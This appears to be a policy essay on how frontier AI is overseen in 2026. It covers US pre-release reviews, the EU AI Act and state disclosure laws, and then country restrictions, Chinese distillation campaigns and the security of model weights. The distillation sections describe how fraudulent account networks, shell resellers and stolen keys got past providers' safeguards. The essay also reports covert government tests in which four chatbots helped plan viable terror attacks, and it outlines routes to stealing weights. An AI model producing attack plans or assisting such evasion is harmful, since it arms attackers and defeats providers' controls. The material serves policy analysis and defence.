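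Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), security agencies first develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.

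If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under terms that protect the company's secrets. The developer and the government also jointly select "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. This arrangement resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing, except that the government helps choose the members. The order also directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate.

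The 30 days in the order are the period before the developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as the period before the model's release. The partners get the model before the public does. If a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and the partners receive it on 31 March, the government has had its full 30 days, but the public still has no release date, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. The order also sets no test that the model must pass and doesn't specify what happens if officials dislike what they find.

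The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press reads the clause as forbidding that approach, but the wording is somewhat weaker than a ban. It prevents agencies from using this section as authority for a licence but does not affect their powers under other laws. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted, and ten days later his department required a licence for two models under export law.

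Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer whose review takes longer than 30 days therefore can't sue under the order, and neither can a company that the government leaves off the list of partners.

### A seven-page framework

The agencies had until 1 August, 60 days, to design the details, and they finished on time. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a report from the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The White House has not published it, and Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, is suing for the text. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) quotes an official who told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't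 mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed at White House meetings on 4 August. They told Axios that it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", but doesn't clearly define either phrase. That definition may be broader than the executive order's, which covers only cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the order's threshold, yet it could easily count as a national security risk.

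The difference matters because officials also worry about dangers that a benchmark of hacking skill would not reveal. In covert tests in spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, got four popular chatbots to help plan physical terrorist attacks, and outside experts judged the plans viable. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that all four had shown some resistance.

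During the review, the developer would hold the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it, and restrict its own employees' use of it. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model. Protect Democracy's brief takes these details from press reports. If they are accurate, the limit on employees could be the most burdensome requirement for a company whose engineers rely on the newest model in their work. It might also be one of the most useful, because it would reduce the harm a model could do inside the company before anyone had finished testing it.

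The framework leaves out open-weight models and, according to Axios, explicitly doesn't restrict them once they are released. A practical argument for this is that a review could slow down American developers of open models but not Chinese ones. Developers take part because they want to be in the government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that", according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

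But a review before release is arguably most valuable for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Mark MacCarthy argued in August for including such models in the reviews, in an article that Protect Democracy submitted to the court. Officials told the industry on 4 August that they were considering doing so, according to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. If open models are no more than a year behind closed ones, the exemption will soon apply to models with abilities that the government now wants to examine for a month.

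The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that know the details. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and that smaller and open-source laboratories feared the framework would entrench the dominant ones. A small developer can't plan for a review whose threshold it doesn't know. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Allies have wanted that kind of guarantee since June.

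### What the lawsuit has revealed

Protect Democracy asked four government offices for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued them on 1 September. Two weeks later, the White House science office released 132 pages. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus published some of them, which were almost entirely redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) says he learned little from them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

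On 30 October the government said it would withhold all 30 records it had found in response to a narrowed version of the request. It had to supply an index describing each one, and the index is more informative than the redacted pages. One record is the framework, and another is a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record on the legal authority for the process. The other 28 are messages sent to AI laboratories between 25 June and 17 September that name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

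The government argues that it must protect these names because they come from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. Apparently, then, a laboratory sends in customers' names and the government replies with the names it has cleared. The first message predates the framework by five weeks, so officials were approving customers before they had finished writing the rules.

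The index also makes the government's position on secrecy harder to follow. The government is withholding the framework partly under the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. But in August the official quoted by Axios implied that the framework was unclassified, and the executive order calls for classifying only the benchmarking process. The framework may repeat some details of the benchmark, or officials may have classified it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed.

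### How voluntary is "voluntary"?

GPT-5.6 is the best test of the review process so far, because OpenAI released it while the process was taking shape. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the model to partners the government had vetted, and officials approved each customer's access. The restriction became public on 26 June, and OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July.

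OpenAI's participation was formally voluntary. No public order compelled it, and the delay was much shorter than the 30 days that the executive order allows for the government's own access. OpenAI also supported testing. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reported that, on the day Trump signed the order, the company had published a paper calling for mandatory tests of the most powerful models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had first agreed to let a federal testing centre examine their models in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed similar agreements before the order.

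However, those agreements covered testing, and in June the government was also deciding who could be a customer. A company can share a model with government testers without losing sales. If it waits for officials to approve each buyer, its revenue depends on their decisions, and so does its customers' access to a tool that those customers' competitors may already have.

The consequences of refusing are also unclear. According to David Sacks' disputed account, the June export order followed Anthropic's refusal to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and OpenAI received its own request within two weeks of that order. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal commentary, had predicted that participation might become nearly mandatory because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and invite national security scrutiny.

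Protect Democracy claims in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The published evidence doesn't quite support that. It shows that officials chose early customers and that one model reached the public soon afterwards, but not that officials used the framework to forbid a release. However, a developer could drop or delay a model after a bad review without the public knowing, because neither the developer nor the government has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

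Outsiders know about the review of GPT-6 Astra only because OpenAI mentioned it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early September that the company had submitted the model for review and that the process had been "productive". If the review began after OpenAI announced on 7 August that it would seek one, it took less than four weeks. Altman didn't explain what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result, so his remark is evidence that OpenAI was satisfied with the process, but not that the process made Astra safer.

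On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If a company lets its auditor publish, outsiders could see findings that the framework doesn't give them. The accord covers how companies supervise themselves and doesn't replace the review of individual models.

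### Europe's powers after release

The European Union relies on binding law. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after one of its models meets the AI Act's computation threshold, or after the company learns that the model will meet it, so the notice can arrive while the model is still in training. The company must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold for the same duties if it has similar capabilities or impact. In either case, the company doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases the model.

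Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Its AI Office can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for API access or the source code. The Commission can then request that the company fix a fault, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it.

In the EU, unlike in the US, a company that ignores an official request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. For one with a turnover of €100 million, it would be €15 million, because 3% of turnover is only €3 million.

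The EU's duties for high-risk models also cover open-weight models, which the American framework exempts, but enforcement is harder once people have downloaded them. For hosted models, the Commission's main weakness is that it has no right to delay a release while it finishes an evaluation. It has strong powers over models already on the European market, but a dangerous one could be in use for weeks before the Commission acted. The American process reviews models before release, when a review is more useful, but gives the reviewers no formal power.

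### State laws on disclosure

California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models. California's has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models above the state's computation threshold, and it places further duties on those with annual revenue over $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of it and describing any role outside evaluators played.

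Developers in California must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's law also protects employees who warn of serious risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the larger developers. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties to publish but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

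These sums are small for a company with billions in revenue, and neither state can block a release. The laws work mainly by making developers commit publicly, so that regulators, journalists and employees can check whether companies keep their promises. Under California's law, developers mostly choose those promises themselves. Even so, OpenAI's stated criteria for judging dangerous models are public, unlike the federal government's.

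| | US order and framework | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order; the government has published no statute as authority for the review | EU regulation | State statutes |
| Trigger | The NSA's director finds that a model passes a classified cyber threshold | Training computation, or designation by the Commission | Training computation; most duties apply only to developers with revenue over $500 million |
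| Deadline | Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get the model | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold | Report on the model by its release; incident reports within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) |
| Power to stop a release | None under the order | No approval needed beforehand; the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, with fines for refusal | None; penalties for breaking the duties |
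| Publication | Classified benchmark; framework and partners' names withheld | Public list of the models with systemic risk; companies' confidential information protected | Developers publish their frameworks and model reports |
| Appeal | The order creates no enforceable rights | EU courts can review decisions and change fines | The attorney general has to go to court, where the developer can contest the case |

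The American column is the only one with no route of appeal, though a developer might well prefer it for its short review and lack of fines. Judges can cancel a fine that the Commission imposes unfairly. But if an American official doesn't clear a customer, the order gives the developer and the customer no way to challenge the decision, and the customer may never learn that officials considered its name.

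### The case for secrecy

Officials have a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean little. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests for the government's AI centre, made the same point in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* about a chemistry test that models had never seen. A published cyber benchmark could also show attackers which techniques work.

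Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is harder to decide. A public list would show foreign spies whose accounts to steal, and unauthorised users seem to have reached Mythos through other people's access. It would also reveal the laboratories' customers. But Anthropic named its launch partners when it announced Glasswing, and the government could publish its criteria for choosing partners without naming any of them.

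The argument for secrecy is weakest for the seven pages of rules. The government has already shown them to the companies whose models it reviews, so secrecy mostly affects smaller competitors, researchers and legislators. Protect Democracy's brief makes this complaint on behalf of California, where legislators were voting on AI standards in late August without having seen the federal ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. The Next Web reported that the groups behind one such letter disagreed about how strict the review should be but agreed that the government should disclose how it reviews models.

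Civil-liberties groups' main fear is a licensing system that nobody voted for. If a company needs the government's goodwill to sell its best product, officials could reward friends and punish critics without issuing an order that a court could review. Protect Democracy points out that this administration has already retaliated against an AI company for limiting how its technology could be used. The group has no evidence that officials have abused the framework in this way, but abuse would be very hard to detect under the present rules because outsiders can't compare the customers that officials cleared with those they passed over.

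### Proposals for a different process

OpenAI has objected to making the June process permanent, although it has called for mandatory testing. These positions are consistent if OpenAI accepts government testing of models but not government approval of individual customers. It also has a commercial interest in that combination. The Decoder notes that compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded developers and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market. Having to get each customer approved, however, hurts the company selling the model.

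Anthropic welcomed the executive order as "an important step", but it wants Congress to set out the process in a statute. A statute could tell a developer in advance what evidence the government needs, how long it has to decide and where to appeal. Anthropic could not rely on any of this when Lutnick's letter arrived in June. But statutes are slow to change, and models have quickly reached the top of existing tests, so a pass mark written into law in 2026 could soon be useless. Congress would do better to set the procedure in law and leave the tests to an agency.

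Safety advocates object that developers can decline the review. Careful companies will probably submit their models anyway, but those most in need of a review have the strongest reason to avoid it. The advocates want binding rules that include the power to stop a release. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies made a broader request, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing the most advanced AI research. The administration replies that heavy regulation would slow American companies and help China. That is a serious argument against long delays, but a weaker one against a compulsory 30-day review, since the leading companies already accept a voluntary one.

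The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a smaller change that wouldn't require a new licensing law. It objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch mistakes. It recommends that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models before the agencies decide, and that the standards agency NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

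These centres have the secure buildings and technical staff the work requires. They don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the government, and several already work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. They could probably catch technical errors but would be less likely to resist political pressure. Publishing the criteria for partners seems the better half of the proposal. It would cost little, reveal no secrets about any model, and give a rejected hospital or security company grounds to complain.

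Congress has not yet settled any of this. In June, a bipartisan group of members circulated a discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Such a bill could remove the states' disclosure duties, so its value depends on whether the federal duties are at least as strong. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the Government Accountability Office's covert tests, is expected to lead the Senate's homeland security committee. She has said that a major attack planned with AI is only a matter of time unless Congress acts.

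## Keeping hosted models out of excluded countries

American developers refused to sell their models in some countries long before the export order and government reviews of 2026. OpenAI's products are unavailable in China. Companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already had no access to Anthropic's commercial services when it tightened its rules in September 2025, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic sets this limit in its terms of service, so it has to find out for itself where its customers are and who owns them.

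### From location to ownership

The simplest rule is to keep a list of supported countries and let only people in those countries open an account. A company elsewhere can get around this rule by opening an office in a supported country. Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated abroad, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025).

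Anthropic therefore barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an excluded jurisdiction, wherever it operates. The ban expressly includes entities more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in those places. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. It also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude to build military applications or train competing models. The Decoder reported that the Financial Times thought the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

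Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Munich. Multiplying the shares gives the Shanghai company 36% of the Munich firm, which is below the limit. But the Shanghai company controls the holding company, which controls the firm, so it can decide what the firm does. Anthropic's announcement didn't specify how to calculate indirect ownership, though its broader wording about control suggests Anthropic would exclude the firm.

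A German programmer at that firm would lose access to Claude, while a Chinese citizen at a German-owned company next door would keep it. The June export order applied by nationality and shut out both.

### What a provider can observe

A provider has to infer location and ownership from indirect evidence.

| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Roughly where the last visible computer in the connection is | The user's nationality and employer, and whether the user is somewhere else |
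| Payment details | Where the card's issuer is, and that someone could pay with it | Whether the cardholder is the user, or knows about the purchase |
| Identity document | Who the registered person is, and usually their nationality | Who uses the account afterwards, and for whom |
| Company records | Registered owners | Owners hidden behind other companies, and control without formal ownership |
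| Pattern of use | Whether many accounts are acting together | In most cases, who is directing them |

The provider receives the first two signals anyway, so checking them takes little effort, but they are also the easiest to get wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign it attributes to the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, in which most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. A filter that blocked only Chinese addresses would have let those accounts through.

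An identity check is stronger evidence, but it slows down honest customers and costs money. Anthropic's systems can trigger one when an account shows signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an excluded country, and the company bans accounts that fail. This spares most users the check, but an abusive account that looks normal may also avoid it.

No technical signal reveals ownership. Anthropic says that MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, ran a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic inferred from this that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations for training. The inference is plausible, but Anthropic had to investigate the company to reach it, and a provider can't do that for every customer.

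### When someone else sells the model

A business that buys Claude through a cloud provider can build the model into its own product. Customers may then reach that product through a routing service, which offers many companies' models under a single account.

Each company in this chain mainly knows its own customer, not that customer's users. The last seller is therefore best placed to apply a country rule to the person typing the request, but it has a weak incentive to do so. It loses a sale by turning someone away, while much of the harm from a wrong decision falls on others.

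A developer can require its resellers to enforce the rule and cut off those that don't. But cutting off a large reseller also cuts off its honest customers. The developer may also struggle to identify the customer at fault. US security agencies have described requests that passed through cloud providers and through aggregators that strip out identifying details, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

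Some resellers exist mainly to get around the country rules. These proxy services open accounts under false identities, or use access keys stolen from real companies, and sell access to people in excluded countries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, across Anthropic's own service and third-party clouds. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. It also mixed the traffic of AI laboratories with that of unrelated customers, which made the laboratories harder to spot.

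### The accusations of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, accusing the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models through distillation. The company said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, according to The News. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the committee in written testimony that Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

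Eleven days later, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for over 150,000, or about 1%. Each account averaged roughly 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

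The individual requests often looked harmless too. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar prompts, all about the same narrow skills. The laboratories mostly wanted Claude's coding, use of software tools and step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and reply to politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship.

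Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible. It cited network addresses, shared infrastructure and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

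### Larger numbers by September

By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. It gave totals for five of them, covering periods of very different lengths.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
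| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, which The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* gives as "nearly 200 million". DeepSeek's daily average in July was more than five times its total in the February announcement. Its traffic may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it.

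The same uncertainty affects the figures for Alibaba. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, Tom's Hardware reported. The September total is five times as large and covers a partly overlapping period, so the two figures shouldn't be added.

The laboratories used their accounts at very different rates. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. During ten days of Moonshot's campaign, 5,380 accounts sent almost 300,000 requests, or fewer than six per account per day. A usage limit on each account might have caught Alibaba, but it would have missed Moonshot unless it was low enough to block nearly all users.

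Anthropic says that Moonshot made those requests on behalf of its own customers. People who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model got answers from Claude, and Moonshot kept at least some of the conversations for training. DeepSeek did the same with some of its users. The customers had apparently not been told, and a few sent very sensitive material. One, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person. Another was handling data from a Russian defence agency. The rule meant to keep such users away from an American model had failed, and Anthropic received their data.

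SenseTime, the remaining laboratory, bought some of its training data from vendors, who got it from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. Location and identity checks can't stop this kind of copying, because the person talking to Claude may have been a legitimate customer.

### Replies and independent evidence

The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not distillation, which leaves open whether Moonshot ran the accounts. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime. He called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic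 and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry.

He is right about the technique. Distillation isn't illegal, and American developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to the false accounts, the evasion of its country rule and the breach of its terms, which forbid training a competitor on Claude's answers without permission. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

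Outsiders can verify that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and expanded them into 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 in a similar way in April 2025. These documents openly describe distillation, but they don't show who ran the fake accounts or how many there were.

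For that, the public depends mostly on Anthropic, which hasn't released the logs others would need to repeat the count. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and it used the February cases to argue for tighter export controls. The best support for its account came in September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory naming six companies, five of which were also among Anthropic's seven. The agencies added StepFun and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime, so they evidently didn't just copy Anthropic's list, though they may have relied on information from the same American developers.

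The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. They were more cautious about the Chinese state, saying only that it probably knew of the campaigns. People familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The evidence for large, covert campaigns seems good, but there is much weaker evidence that they explain most of China's progress, because showing that would require knowing how well the same models would have done without Claude's answers.

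### How providers and the government responded

After the February cases, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. It built classifiers to recognise distillation and shared technical clues with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. It now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together, because banning them one at a time had achieved little. It also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, to make Claude's answers less useful to copy.

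In the one clear success Anthropic reports, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic also says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. If both claims are accurate, the strictest limits protected the most capable models, but the laboratories could still learn a good deal from less protected ones.

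One of Reuters' sources described a similar shift between companies, saying that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. The source said that better safeguards had slowed Moonshot, and another said that they had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model. Both sources are anonymous, and new limits on rented computing power also risked causing further delays at about the same time. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that measures against distillation mainly slow the updates between major releases, because those updates depend more on later training than on a large new pretraining run.

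The government moved from complaints toward threats. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mainly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In his memo, he promised that the government would share information with American developers and help them coordinate, ASIS International reported. The State Department sent a cable asking diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments, according to TechRadar. On 23 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions "will be on the table" for covert campaigns that amount to theft. He said the same of the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named on it.

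The September advisory recommended that providers detect suspicious traffic and share what they learn. It also suggested that they secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which could ruin a stolen training set without alerting the thief. But as The Next Web points out, a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing. That customer wouldn't know to appeal or go elsewhere, as they could if their account were closed, and a programmer may put a subtly faulty answer into a product.

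### What exclusion costs

Most people excluded by a country rule have no connection with an AI laboratory or an army. Anthropic's investigation of 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states gives some idea of the proportions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had military uses.

A researcher in an excluded country used Claude to design molecules based on animal venoms, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and antidepressants. The same work could have produced toxic agents. Anthropic's biological filters let it through because they target known weapons, and the company eventually banned the account for evading the regional rule. That rule would exclude the researcher even if the project were purely medical. A program to vet individual scientists wouldn't solve this, because scientists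 in excluded countries couldn't join it while the rule applies.

The ownership rule has a similar drawback for people in supported countries. Employees of a Chinese-owned carmaker in Europe, for example, may need Claude for routine programming, and they can't change who owns the company. Anthropic would reply that the owner could still compel the company to hand over data or use its access for other purposes. That argument is stronger for an AI laboratory's subsidiary than for a carmaker, but the same ownership threshold applies to both.

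Enforcement also reduces privacy. A customer who fails an automated test may have to show identity documents to a private company to keep an account. Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and it could describe the surveillance footage and the Russian data only because it had examined what people sent. That may be justified in a fraud investigation, but the investigators also saw material from people who had no idea that Claude was involved. As a provider gets better at identifying who is behind an account, it also learns more about its innocent users.

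The absence of American products also spurred the growth of China's own models, Dawn reported, since local companies didn't have to compete with ChatGPT or Claude for customers. Blocking distillation may have a similar effect in the long run. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. If American providers cut off those answers, Chinese laboratories will probably fall behind at first, but they will also have a stronger reason to develop methods that don't depend on American models.

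## Keeping model weights where they are

Country rules, identity checks, classifiers and usage limits all act on requests that pass through the provider's machines. Someone who runs a copy of the weights on their own computers never sends such requests, so none of these restrictions applies to them.

A government order to shut down a model also doesn't work on stolen copies. If someone had stolen Fable 5, they could have kept running it after a government letter made Anthropic switch it off in June.

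### What a thief still needs

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, found that a thief needs only two things besides the weights to use a model. One is the model's architecture, meaning how its calculations fit together, which is hard to keep secret and which the thief might infer from the weights. The other is computing power. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would buy at least 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. By comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

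A stolen copy of a model's weights goes out of date because the thief doesn't get later versions, and it is worth less once anyone can download an equally capable model.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks came from people who had legitimately received a copy rather than from a break-in, so they are consistent with the finding that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025. They show that every additional holder of a copy is a risk.

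### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies. They listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. They defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

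| Level | Attacker | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor logins, access controls, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, encryption whenever they move, monitoring of all copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Organised criminals, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Very few people with access, software interfaces that make copying hard, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
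| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations, which they can run more than 100 times a year | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | A network with no outside connection, mathematical proof that key hardware works as designed, eight independent layers |

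(Confidential computing uses special processors to protect data even while a program is working on them.)

An attacker needs only one way in, so strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent encryption can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe.

RAND's experts largely agreed on the two lowest security levels and disagreed most about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. Some also considered the weights unsafe unless a company cut the number of people with access to a few dozen at most, which others called unnecessary or impractical.

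RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". One obstacle is that the copy of a model that serves customers needs an outside connection, even if the developer keeps spare copies on an isolated network. Withholding a model from general sale therefore makes its weights easier to guard, provided the developer also keeps the model off most of its own servers. Anthropic sells Mythos through several clouds, which makes its weights harder to guard.

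### What developers claim and what Europe asks

Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of its security in May 2025, when it first applied its ASL-3 protections. It said it had added more than 100 security controls and that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks. It aimed to be highly protected against most attackers, including criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states that attack without a specific target. That aim did not cover states that single out Anthropic or about ten other groups of similar ability.

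Anthropic's standard resembled RAND's SL3 but was weaker on insiders. RAND's level covers disgruntled employees in general, while Anthropic's covered only employees who had no access to the systems that process weights and couldn't request it. The standard therefore left out the people best placed to take the weights, although Anthropic did introduce a control on their access. They must give a reason, use a physical security key and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

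Anthropic said it left out the strongest attackers because the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That was plausible for a model whose main danger was helping people with little training make known weapons, since a major state has its own weapons scientists. It is much less plausible for Mythos Preview, which can find unknown flaws in major operating systems. Anthropic may have strengthened its defences in the 11 months between the two models, and it described the 2025 measures as a stage in a longer effort.

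The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gave a personal estimate that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker acknowledged that no such information is public. If the estimate is about right, the laboratories have built defences against criminals, although governments restrict these models largely because they fear other states.

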